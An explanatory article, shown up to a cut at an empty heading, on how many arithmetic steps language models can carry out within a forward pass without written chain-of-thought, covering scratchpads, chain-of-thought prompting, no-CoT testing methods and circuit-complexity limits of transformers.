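# Multi-step arithmetic in language models without written steps

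## What it means to solve a problem without writing the steps

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. When asked "What is 17 × 24?", it can write the partial results 340 and 68 before the total, or it can write 408 straight away. Once the partial results are in the text, the model can use them to work out the total. If it answers straight away, any calculation has to take place inside the model. Since 2021, researchers have studied how many steps of arithmetic a model can carry out internally, how training can increase that number, and on which problems long written reasoning does better.

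### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Nearly all large models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) presents as the standard architecture. A transformer represents each token by a long list of numbers, called its activations, and passes these through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. In each layer, attention brings in information from the activations of earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Course slides from the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology (2025) describe each token's activations as a stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, and attention moves information from one token's stream to another's.

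The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does with its input. Training sets them, and they then stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations differ for each text.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one token. The program adds this token to the end of the text and starts the next pass on the longer text. Within a pass, information moves only up through the layers or across from earlier tokens to later ones, so layer 5 can't use a number computed in layer 30. Once the model has written that number as a token, every layer can use it in the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in a standard transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only in this way. This bottleneck interests them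 because it makes the written steps a good place to monitor what a model is doing.

Such written steps are usually called chain-of-thought, or CoT. Writing them gives a model a full pass through its layers for every token of its working. If it must answer immediately, it has only one pass, in which it can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Later proofs have made this limit precise, and some newer designs loosen it by running the same layers several times for each token.

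Two older terms help describe what an immediate answer requires. Parametric knowledge is information stored in a model's weights, such as the fact that uranium is element 92 or that 3 + 2 makes 5, as opposed to information in the prompt. Forward chaining means starting from what is known and deriving new values until the wanted one appears. A model that solves a multi-step problem immediately would have to do something like "forward chaining with parametric knowledge", though researchers seldom use that phrase. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "implicit reasoning", defined as multi-step inference carried out entirely in the model's hidden activations. Another survey, *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), uses the same term. "Latent reasoning" means much the same, and "no-CoT" usually refers to the test condition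 in which the model may not write any steps.

### One small problem, worked in several ways

*Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2023) used problems small enough to follow by hand, such as "D=A+2, A=1, B=A+1, C=3+B. What is C?"

A forward-chaining solver repeatedly solves the leftmost unsolved equation whose inputs it already has. It skips D=A+2 at first because A is unknown, and starts with A=1. It then returns to D=A+2 and gets D=3, followed by B=2 and finally C=5. The answer doesn't depend on D, so D=A+2 is a distractor, but a solver that only moves forward can't distinguish distractors from useful equations.

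Backward chaining starts from the quantity asked for, C. C depends on B, B depends on A, and A is 1. The solver then fills in B=2 and C=5 and never computes D. A shorter solution lists only A=1, B=2, C=5, but in that case the solver has worked out that D is irrelevant without writing that down.

Leaving that work unwritten lowered accuracy. Aoki and colleagues trained small language models to write solutions in each of these styles, using problems that needed up to five equations, and then tested them on problems that needed up to twelve. On the twelve-equation problems, a model that wrote only the shortest path was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% when it wrote out every solvable equation, including distractors, and 99.5% with backward chaining. The models date from the early days of this research and the problems are artificial, so the percentages are a poor guide to how present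 systems perform. But the results show that a solution can have written steps and still leave a hard part of the reasoning unwritten.

In full chain-of-thought, the same problem might be written as A=1, B=A+1, B=1+1, B=2, C=3+B, C=3+2, C=5. Each step takes one lookup or one addition. When the model has to produce the 5, both numbers it needs are a few tokens back in the text.

Without written steps, the model has to represent the values 1, 2 and 5 as patterns in its activations. Suppose, with layer numbers invented for illustration, that when the model processes B=A+1, it retrieves the 1 from the previous equation and computes the 2 in layer 12. When it processes C=3+B, it can retrieve that 2 only in layers above 12, because the 2 doesn't exist in earlier layers. If it computes the 5 by layer 20, the tokens of the question "C?" must retrieve the 5 in a later layer. A longer chain needs more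 layers, until the model has none left. The distractor D needs no additional layers, because it depends only on A and the model can compute it alongside B.

In principle, the order of the equations also matters, because the model's computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. If the problem began with C=3+B and ended with A=1, the model could not compute any value until the last equation, and would then have to compute the whole chain in the layers above the final few tokens.

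Researchers can check for such values with probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a variable's value from the activations of one layer at one token. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) trained probes on nine open models, with 3 to 34 billion weights, using problems such as A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?. Before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything, the best probe recovered B, which takes one addition, about half the time, and A, which takes two, about 18% of the time. Once the model was writing its steps, the figures rose to nearly 100%. Changing the order of the equations made little difference. So these models worked the values out as they wrote. The experiment doesn't establish whether they could have done so earlier, since each model had just seen three worked examples and was about to write out a solution.

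*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) tested models on multi-step addition and subtraction problems, requiring them to answer directly without writing the steps. Models with about 7 billion weights rarely succeeded, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times the size, got more than half of the five-step problems right. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on 500 arithmetic problems under the same kind of restriction.

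The idea that values appear in order through the layers is a simplification. Pan and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence for it, mostly from questions that link two facts. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that, at the last token of such questions, probes could often detect the final answer in an earlier layer than the intermediate fact it was supposed to depend on.

### What makes arithmetic large

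"Large" arithmetic can mean several things, and a model may do well on one but badly on another. The most obvious is longer numbers. If A were 48,317 and B were A+76,905, the problem would have the same structure as before, but every addition would involve five columns and their carries. Aoki and colleagues avoided this difficulty by adding modulo 100, so no value had more than two digits. Kudo and colleagues allowed only single digits.

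A problem can also have more operations without being deeper. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a machine that works in parallel can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in three rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of such sums this way, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of terms. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on computer-generated expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. One was (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. It has six operations and equals 2,034. The subtraction 77 − −56 can be done at any time before the last step, but the other five operations form a chain starting with −35 × 23, in which each needs the result of the one before.

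The length of that chain is the problem's serial depth, which a forward pass has the least room for. B and C in the small example form a short chain, while a problem with twelve variables, each defined by the one before it, forms a long one even if every step only adds 1. Authors count depth differently. Aoki and colleagues include the starting equation A=1 and so give the example a depth of three, whereas Kudo and colleagues count only operations and would give it two.

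Some problems also require the model to recall facts that the prompt does not supply. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" These contain almost no arithmetic. The model must retrieve an age from its weights and use it to retrieve an element. Each use of one result as the input to the next step is a hop. Adding an age at death to the number of crusades also requires two retrievals, but these can run in parallel. Greenblatt found that models did better on sums of several facts than on chains of the same number of facts.

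Another of his experiments suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the facts. He gave Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, tables in the prompt that listed the possible facts for every hop. With the problem and tables repeated, the model followed two and three hops without error. When it had to find the facts in its weights, it answered fewer than a third of the two-hop questions correctly. The comparison is not quite fair, because following a table takes little more than matching strings of text.

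### Testing a model that must answer at once

A no-CoT test has to stop the model from writing out its work, as it normally does with a hard problem. Greenblatt showed the model ten solved arithmetic examples, then asked for the number alone in the same format, with "no explanation, no words, no reasoning". For models that allow it, he also began the reply with "Answer:", so the next token had to start the answer. Subramani, in a September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra, told the model to "emit the final answer on your very first token" and to reply with exactly one word.

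Telling a model not to write steps is not enough, because many current models generate reasoning tokens that the user never sees. Testers therefore check that the company's interface reports zero reasoning tokens. It reported zero for all 540 of Subramani's samples from each model, and for all 71,000 samples in one set of runs in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the start of each reply and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong, but acknowledged that some reasoning might have gone unreported. Test results are percentages of right answers, which some researchers convert into a time horizon, the time that a person would need for the tasks a model can only just manage.

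Even in a well-run test, a model may answer correctly because it saw the problem in training and memorised the solution. Greenblatt first tested Opus 4.5 on well-known collections of competition problems, including past papers of the American contests AMC and AIME, and it got 80 to 90% right without written steps. It did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which showed that it had memorised solutions. On 907 problems from less familiar sources, it scored 45%, and its accuracy fell steadily as the difficulty rose. Generating problems at random is a stronger safeguard, since nobody can have published the answer to an expression that a program has just made up. Subramani wrote new questions for the same reason.

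Shortcuts are harder to rule out. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on familiar problems without the intended steps. In the small example, a model could add every number outside D's equation, 1 + 1 + 3, and get 5 without working out B. If the last equation were C=3−B, the correct answer would be 1, but a model that subtracted 3 from its running total would get −1. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models made this kind of mistake, treating subtraction as if the order of the numbers did not matter. The models' accuracy collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the equations. On factual questions, a lucky guess can also be a shortcut. Greenblatt chose his question patterns so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which appear so often next to Andrew Johnson's name that supplying the name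 hardly counts as a step.

A model can also do some of its reasoning in the output. If the reply may contain a few words before the answer, those words can hold a partial result. Even when the reply contains only the answer, its length matters. Each token comes from a new forward pass, so a model that writes a long number or a piece of code gets more passes than one that writes a single token. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* therefore separates its 31 short-answer benchmarks from six that require longer text.

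Subramani also took GPT-6 Astra's errors on the longest chains of facts as a sign that the model was not working through the steps in hidden reasoning. One question led from Albert Einstein's birthplace through a river, a capital city, its airport and an inventor's surname to a chemical element, and the model got it right in only 20% of attempts. When the question started from Belgrade, the capital in that chain, the model was right every time.

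## Written steps as the remedy for failed arithmetic, 2021–2023

In 2021 language models could write short computer programs but were poor at working out what those programs would return, and OpenAI's GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed these failures partly to models having to answer in a single forward pass. A model has the same layers for 2 + 2 as for a ten-digit sum, so it can't do more computation when the problem is harder. They kept the model's design but changed the task, letting the model write as much intermediate text as it needed before answering, in what they called a scratchpad.

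### Scratchpads

For 29 + 57, the model adds 9 and 7 in the scratchpad, writes down 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8 before giving the answer, 86. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned existing models of 2 million to 1 billion weights on such examples, training them further on this one task. The 100,000 training sums had up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models trained with a scratchpad learned to add, but those trained only on questions and answers did not, even at a billion weights. On sums of nine and ten digits, the answer-only models failed completely, while the scratchpad models improved steadily with size.

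The scratchpad models had also seen more informative training data, which could have explained their better results. To test this, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned with a scratchpad and trained them again to answer directly. The retrained models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad, so the benefit seemed to come from writing the steps while answering. However, the retraining removed all the steps at once, and researchers only later tried removing them gradually.

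On harder tasks, scratchpads improved scores, but the scores stayed low. A model with 137 billion weights, shown four solved examples, evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. For Python programs, the scratchpad was a trace, in which the model wrote each line in the order the program would execute it, followed by the current value of every variable. Tracing lowered accuracy at first. After training on 374 programming tasks, the 137-billion-weight model correctly predicted the results of 10.3% of human-written test programs directly and 5.1% with a trace. After another 17,000 programs, written by a model, were added to the training data, it scored 5.1% directly and 17.3% with a trace. Still more data raised the score with a trace to 26.6%.

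### Worked examples in the prompt

Written steps also helped with word problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the test problems when fine-tuned on full written solutions, but 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the final answer. They estimated from the trend that, even with written solutions, fine-tuning alone would need a model of 10<sup>16</sup> weights to reach 80%, about 57,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3.

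A few months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got large gains without any training. They put eight solved problems in the prompt and varied only whether the solutions showed their steps. One test question concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

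The table shows some of their scores for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, as percentages of correct answers. The first number in each pair is for direct answers, and the second is for answers after written steps.

| Model (number of weights) | One-step problems | MultiArith (several steps) | GSM8K (two to eight steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 13.5 → 3.9 | 4.5 → 2.8 | 4.0 → 2.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 90.9 → 88.8 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 15.6 → 46.9 |
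| PaLM, 8 billion | 41.8 → 46.6 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 4.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 94.1 → 94.1 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 17.9 → 56.9 |

Writing out the steps did not help large models on one-step problems but helped them a great deal on longer ones, as one would expect if a forward pass can carry out only a few steps in sequence. Small models improved little and often did worse, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

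Wei and colleagues also tested why written steps help, using Google's LaMDA with 137 billion weights. It scored 6.5% on GSM8K when answering directly and 14.3% when writing full steps. When it wrote a row of dots as long as the necessary equation, it scored 6.4%, so extra tokens without content did not help it. (Greenblatt later found models that could use such filler tokens.) Writing the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, and writing only an equation gave 5.4%. That the equation alone didn't help suggests that much of the difficulty in GSM8K lies in understanding the story. A test of PaLM also suggests this, since its score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6% when a calculator program redid the arithmetic in its written steps. The GSM8K gains are therefore weaker evidence about arithmetic itself than they appear to be.

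*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that solved examples were optional. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" before the answer, with no examples, raised a large GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

### How finely to write the steps

By 2023 researchers had moved on to asking which kind of written steps worked best. In the study of chained equations such as A=1, B=A+1, Aoki and colleagues varied both how the model produced its solution and the route it took. One method gave only the answer. A second wrote the whole chain and the answer in one run. A third wrote one step, added it to the problem and started again from the longer text, and a fourth did the same one token at a time. The models were versions of T5 and BART, both small even then.

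Writing any steps worked better than giving only the answer. Among the versions that wrote steps, generating one step at a time worked best and generating the whole chain in a single run worked worst. In single runs, the models had apparently learned how long a solution usually is. On problems with twelve equations, they wrote chains that were too short, closer in length to those they had trained on.

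The choice of which steps to write mattered more as the problems grew. When models generated one step at a time, those that wrote only the shortest path got 99.3% of six-equation problems right, nearly matching models that wrote fuller solutions (solving every solvable equation, or backward chaining). Their accuracy fell to 95.7% on eight equations, and they were far behind on twelve. The fuller solutions did not help when the model had to produce everything in a single run.

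Aoki and colleagues examined 32 wrong answers from the shortest-path models. In 53% of them, the model had miscopied an equation, for example writing B=6+A where the problem had B=2+A. In others, it skipped the copying and put in a random value. Both errors nearly disappeared with the fuller routes, so the unwritten search for the shortest path may have caused them. By contrast, Gontier and colleagues had found in 2020 that models generalised better to long chains of reasoning when they wrote no steps. Differences in output format may explain the disagreement.

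### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) were more pessimistic, arguing in *Faith and Fate* that written steps would not be enough. They tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. They drew each solution as a computation graph, in which every value is a point with arrows running to it from the values it depends on.

To multiply 7 by 49, one computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The longest path through the graph of these steps runs from 9 to 63, to the carried 6, to 34 and to 343. Dziri and colleagues call its length the reasoning depth, which is the serial depth of the chosen method. They also divided the number of points in the graph by this depth to estimate how many values a solver has to handle at the same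 time. Longer numbers increase both measures.

Accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer. In tests between January and May 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. With two four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy was 4%. *Faith and fate*, Dziri's (2023) summary for her institute's blog, reports that solved examples with a scratchpad raised GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit numbers to 92%, but it stayed near zero on the largest problems.

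Lack of practice was one possible cause, so Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems, with sizes up to three digits by three and four digits by two. It became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes. On four digits by three, it got 2% right, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). Fine-tuning on written steps also led to near-perfect scores on familiar sizes and failure on larger ones. The team kept training for about 60 passes through the answer-only data, at a cost of $50,000, hoping for grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising, but it did not happen. The way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens did not seem to be the cause either, since a smaller model that they trained from scratch with one token per digit still failed at three-digit products.

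### Pattern matching and compounding error

Dziri and colleagues made two arguments based on these results. The first was that a model learns many fragments of worked problems rather than the method of multiplication, and succeeds when a new problem is made up of familiar fragments.

A model can get the first and last digits of a product right without multiplying the numbers in full. Dziri and colleagues calculated how much knowing certain input digits reduces the uncertainty about an output digit, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last digits of the two numbers completely determine the last digit of the product, so the score is 1. The score is 0.79 for predicting the product's first digit from the first digits of the two numbers. The models often got both ends of an answer right but the middle wrong.

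Fragments of the models' written solutions also appeared in the training data far more often when the final answer was right. But wrong solutions would have fewer matches even if the model had learned the method and only made an error applying it, because a fragment that contains a mistake can't match any correctly solved training problem.

One model's training with written steps did not include four-digit by two-digit multiplication. When it multiplied numbers of that size, 82.3% of its correct answers followed written steps with at least one error. Dziri and colleagues suspected that the model remembered these products from its original training. It may also have computed some of them in its layers, independently of what it wrote. The researchers could not check because they had no access to the model's activations.

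The second argument, that errors compound, applies even to a model that knows the method. If each step has a 1% chance of error and no errors are corrected, a hundred-step solution is right only about 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues proved that under such conditions the chance of failure approaches certainty as problems grow, except for a small chance of recovering by luck. The models' written solutions were consistent with this. Early values were almost all correct, the share of correct values fell towards zero deeper in the graph, and wrong values came more often from correct calculations on wrong inputs than from new mistakes. But the proof assumes that the error rate per step stays fixed and that the model never goes back to check.

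Later models have done better with written steps than was forecast. A June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test that lets models reason before answering, found three models that made no mistakes on products up to nine digits by nine. In May 2025 no model had solved the nine-digit problem. Some models in the 2025 test rechecked their own results, which the compounding argument does not account for. The failure to extrapolate is also less general than it looked. Quanta Magazine describes work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who gave a model extra information about each digit's position. After training on 20-digit additions, the model got 98% of 100-digit ones right, compared with about 3% without that information.

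The finding about training on bare answers has held up better. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes experiments in which models with two to twelve layers still solved under 1% of four-digit multiplication problems after standard training. These models were small, though. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score without written steps shows that large models can do several operations internally.

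### The view at the end of 2023

At the end of 2023, researchers broadly agreed that a model needed written steps for any arithmetic beyond a few operations, but they disagreed about how much the steps could help. Wei and colleagues had stressed that direct answers give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and hoped that other ways of prompting would extend the range of tasks it could handle. In November 2023 Dziri wrote that producing text one token at a time is an inherent obstacle that step-by-step solutions cannot remove. She recommended using transformers for tasks where an approximate answer is enough, or combining them with separate planning programs.

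In August 2023, Bob's blog post *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* described an attempt to teach GPT-4 long multiplication as one would teach a person. The method worked for three digits but not for four, and Bob added that the four-digit failure showed only that his own prompt had failed. A similar caution applies to *Faith and Fate*. Dziri and colleagues noted that all three of their tasks belong to a class that transformers can in principle express, so the failures showed what the models had not learned in training and left open what their layers could compute.

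## What a fixed number of layers can compute, 2022–2026

From 2022, researchers used circuit complexity to study what a transformer's layers could compute with ideal weights, which experiments on trained models can't settle. Circuit complexity is the branch of mathematics that measures how many operations a calculation takes and how many of them must follow one another. Multiplying two long numbers takes few operations in sequence, but evaluating a long expression with nested brackets probably takes more than any fixed number of layers can perform.

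### Circuits and three classes of problem

A circuit is a diagram of a calculation on bits. Each gate does one simple operation, such as AND or NOT, and sends the result only to later gates. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can work at the same time, so the depth is the time the calculation would take with unlimited processors.

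A circuit has a fixed number of inputs. Theorists therefore study families of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. Three classes of problem matter most for arithmetic:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. Their gates may be threshold gates, which take any number of bits and check whether at least (or at most) k of them are 1. The number of gates may grow only like a power of n, such as n² or n³, which rules out storing the answer to every possible input.
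- NC1 has the same restriction on size, but each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of n. Doubling the length of the input then adds only a fixed number of levels.
- P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a power of n, even if all the steps must come one after another.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is also in P. Most theorists believe each class is larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved this.

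### Why transformers fall within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Their main assumption is that the model stores each internal number in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length in tokens. That is enough bits to identify any position in the input, but not to encode the whole input. The assumption is roughly realistic, because models store their numbers in 16 or 32 bits, and counting the roughly 2,000 tokens that GPT-3 could read takes 11.

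The proof replaces each part of the model with a small circuit. A function that takes c × log n bits as input has n<sup>c</sup> possible inputs, so a circuit of acceptable size can hold all the answers in a table three levels deep. One set of tables computes how strongly each token attends to each other token, for all pairs at once. A summing circuit adds up these scores, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. More tables scale each token's activations by its score, another summing circuit combines them, and a last set of tables computes the rest of the layer. Each layer takes nine levels and two sums, so the depth of the whole circuit is that amount times the number of layers, plus three levels for reading in the tokens. This total doesn't depend on the length of the text, so a longer text makes the circuit wider without adding depth.

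Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this limit to the parallelism that made transformers successful. Engineers can train transformers on huge amounts of text because the hardware processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

*Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) places transformers in the same class, TC0, even at precision far beyond what computers can use in practice. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that models whose precision doesn't grow with the length of the text can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates. On long enough inputs, these models can't determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

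Li and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier proofs, which add up many numbers and round only the total. Real computers round after every addition, so the order of the terms can change the result. They showed that the TC0 limit still holds with this rounding for numbers with a fixed number of binary places. They left the question open for floating-point numbers, which language models normally use.

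### Which arithmetic is shallow

By this measure, multiplication is easy. A circuit can multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other at the same time, instead of one after another as a person does. It then has to add the results, and adding many numbers is also in TC0. So is division, a result that Li and colleagues credit to Hesse, who published it in full with Allender and Barrington in 2002. Since a shallow method for multiplication exists, the theory gives no reason to expect GPT-4's failures on four-digit products in 2023, but standard training somehow doesn't find that method.

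Evaluating formulas with nested brackets is harder. This problem is complete for NC1, which means that it is in NC1 and that a very shallow circuit can translate any other NC1 problem into it. If TC0 circuits could evaluate all such formulas, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing rearrangements of five objects is also complete for NC1. The input is a long list of instructions such as "swap the first two objects" or "move the last object to the front", and the task is to find where each object ends up. Adding numbers modulo 7 can also involve a long list, but the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a circuit can count them all at once.

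The hardest case is evaluating an arbitrary circuit, a P-complete problem in which each gate may use the results of any earlier gates. Evaluating a long program in which each line combines two earlier variables is the same kind of problem.

| Task | Class | Depth of the known circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding n numbers, or multiplying or dividing two n-digit numbers | TC0 | Constant |
| Evaluating a nested expression, or composing n rearrangements of five objects | Complete for NC1 | Grows with the logarithm of n |
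| Evaluating an arbitrary circuit | Complete for P | Can grow as fast as the circuit's own depth |

### Sixteen steps in four rounds

Logarithmic depth comes from combining steps in pairs before the value they apply to is known. For example, in a chain of 16 instructions, each might multiply the current digit by one number, add another and keep only the last digit. If the first two are "multiply by 2 and add 3" and "multiply by 4 and add 1", together they turn x into 4(2x + 3) + 1 = 8x + 13. Because only the last digit counts, the pair is equivalent to "multiply by 8 and add 3". Starting from 5, the two separate instructions give 3 and then 3 again, and the combined one gives 43, which also ends in 3.

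In the first round, a parallel machine combines the 16 instructions in pairs, leaving 8. The second round leaves 4, the third leaves 2, and the fourth leaves one instruction that has the same effect as all 16. One further step applies it to the starting digit. The machine combines instructions 15 times but needs only four rounds to do so, because all the combinations in a round happen at once. A chain of 1,024 instructions would take ten rounds.

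This works because the combined instruction is no bigger than the two it replaces. If the current value is a single digit, any instruction can be written as a list of ten entries giving the new digit for each old one, and two such lists combine into a third. The chained equations of Aoki and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 100, so they would need lists of 100 entries. With large whole numbers, the method can break down. Applying "square it and add 1" twice gives x⁴ + 2x² + 2, and applying it 16 times gives a polynomial of degree 65,536, so combining the steps no longer saves anything. In an arbitrary circuit, a later gate may need any of the values computed so far, and nobody has found a compact way to combine the steps.

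### What written steps add

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this theory to two school tasks, evaluating expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They did all the arithmetic modulo a prime, so that every number was a single token and number length was not a factor.

They proved that if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, then for any fixed number of layers there is a problem length at which no model answering directly can get every expression right, even if the model's width grows polynomially with that length. The same holds for systems of equations. Both tasks are easy for an ordinary computer, so the difficulty lies in doing the work in parallel, not in the amount of work.

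Feng and colleagues constructed a transformer with five layers and a fixed width that can evaluate expressions of any length by using written steps. At each step it rewrites the expression with one operation carried out. Modulo 11, for example, it turns (4 + 9) × (2 − 5) into 2 × (2 − 5), then 2 × 8, then 5. Attention finds an operation that is ready and copies the rest of the expression, and the small network in each layer looks up the result. Four layers are enough for linear equations, with each written step eliminating one variable from all but one of the equations. The model feeds every written token back into its first layer, so the depth of the whole calculation grows with the length of the solution.

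The experiments matched the theory. On these two tasks and two others, models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models trained on written solutions learned the tasks and also did well on problems longer than those in training.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens before its answer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In their construction, each written token is the output of one gate. Attention retrieves the two earlier values that the next gate needs, and the layer's feedforward network combines them. If the number of written tokens can grow as a power of the input length, the model can solve every problem in P. However, the construction allows different weights for each input length, so it doesn't provide a single model that handles all lengths.

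Li and colleagues proved that writing intermediate tokens doesn't let a model solve any new class of problems if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For example, ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 make only 1,024 possible texts. A wide circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which each token is the one the model would write next.

The proof also helps explain why a row of dots didn't improve LaMDA's performance on word problems in 2022. The dots add positions, but they don't carry results back to the first layer.

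Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on four tasks under three conditions: learning only the final answers, writing out the intermediate results, or receiving those results as extra training targets without being able to read them when answering. The third condition addresses a problem in the 2021 scratchpad experiments, where written steps had also given the models more information to learn from. For composing rearrangements of five objects, only the models that wrote their steps did well. The others mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one object out of five. By contrast, addition modulo 7 is in TC0, and shallow models with the extra training targets managed it at moderate lengths without writing anything, although writing still helped on long inputs.

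### Letting the depth grow

If written steps help by adding depth, more layers should help too. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that a transformer can carry out the pairwise method in its layers, so the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the chain's length. If the current value can take only a fixed number of forms, as in the digit example, a chain of n steps takes about 4 × log₂ n + 5 layers. Some models reach the required depth by running the same layers several times.

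They used this formula to estimate that, among models of ordinary depth, one with 32 layers could follow a chain of 107 steps and one with 80 layers could follow about 440,000. These estimates don't round log₂ n up to a whole number. Their formal statement does, and it guarantees about half those lengths.

Shuffled equations require more computation because the model must also determine which equation follows from which. A related problem is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Merrill and Sabharwal solve it in rounds, each of which doubles the length of the paths the model can detect. For example, two points are connected by a path of at most eight links if some third point lies within four links of both. With 32 layers, this is enough for a network of 128 points, but the construction also needs a filler token for every possible combination of three points, or about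 2.1 million tokens.

Making a model wider is a poor substitute for making it deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a model of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width or number of filler tokens grows polynomially with input length. Filler tokens can therefore help with work a model can do in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps it can follow.

To see whether training finds such methods, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. They measured the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95% accurate. On this task, doubling that length took about 4.8 extra layers, close to the four in their formula. Their fitted line puts the limit at about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Doubling the width of a six-layer model raised the limit by only about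 seven rearrangements.

### Memory and accumulated error

In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared what a model has to learn to multiply with and without written steps. To work out 7 × 26 with written steps, the model answers four easy questions: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. It needs to know only the one-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition. They say the memory needed for multiplication stays roughly constant with written steps, but grows with the square of the number of digits without them.

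They make this point in a remark on the example, without proving it. The estimate is plausible if the model stores a method, since two n-digit numbers have n² pairs of digits to multiply. A model that memorised whole products would need much more, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers.

Their theorems concern a drawback of writing steps, which is that an early mistake can lead to the wrong later questions. They split a model's error into the error it would make on the last question if all the earlier steps were right, and the error that comes from having reached the wrong last question. Without further assumptions, this second part can be arbitrarily large even for a model that is almost right on every question. If small changes in one step cause only limited changes in the next, the error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps or grow exponentially.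 The ever-growing failure that Dziri and colleagues derived in 2023 is therefore not the only possible outcome.

### Unproved conjectures and finite problems

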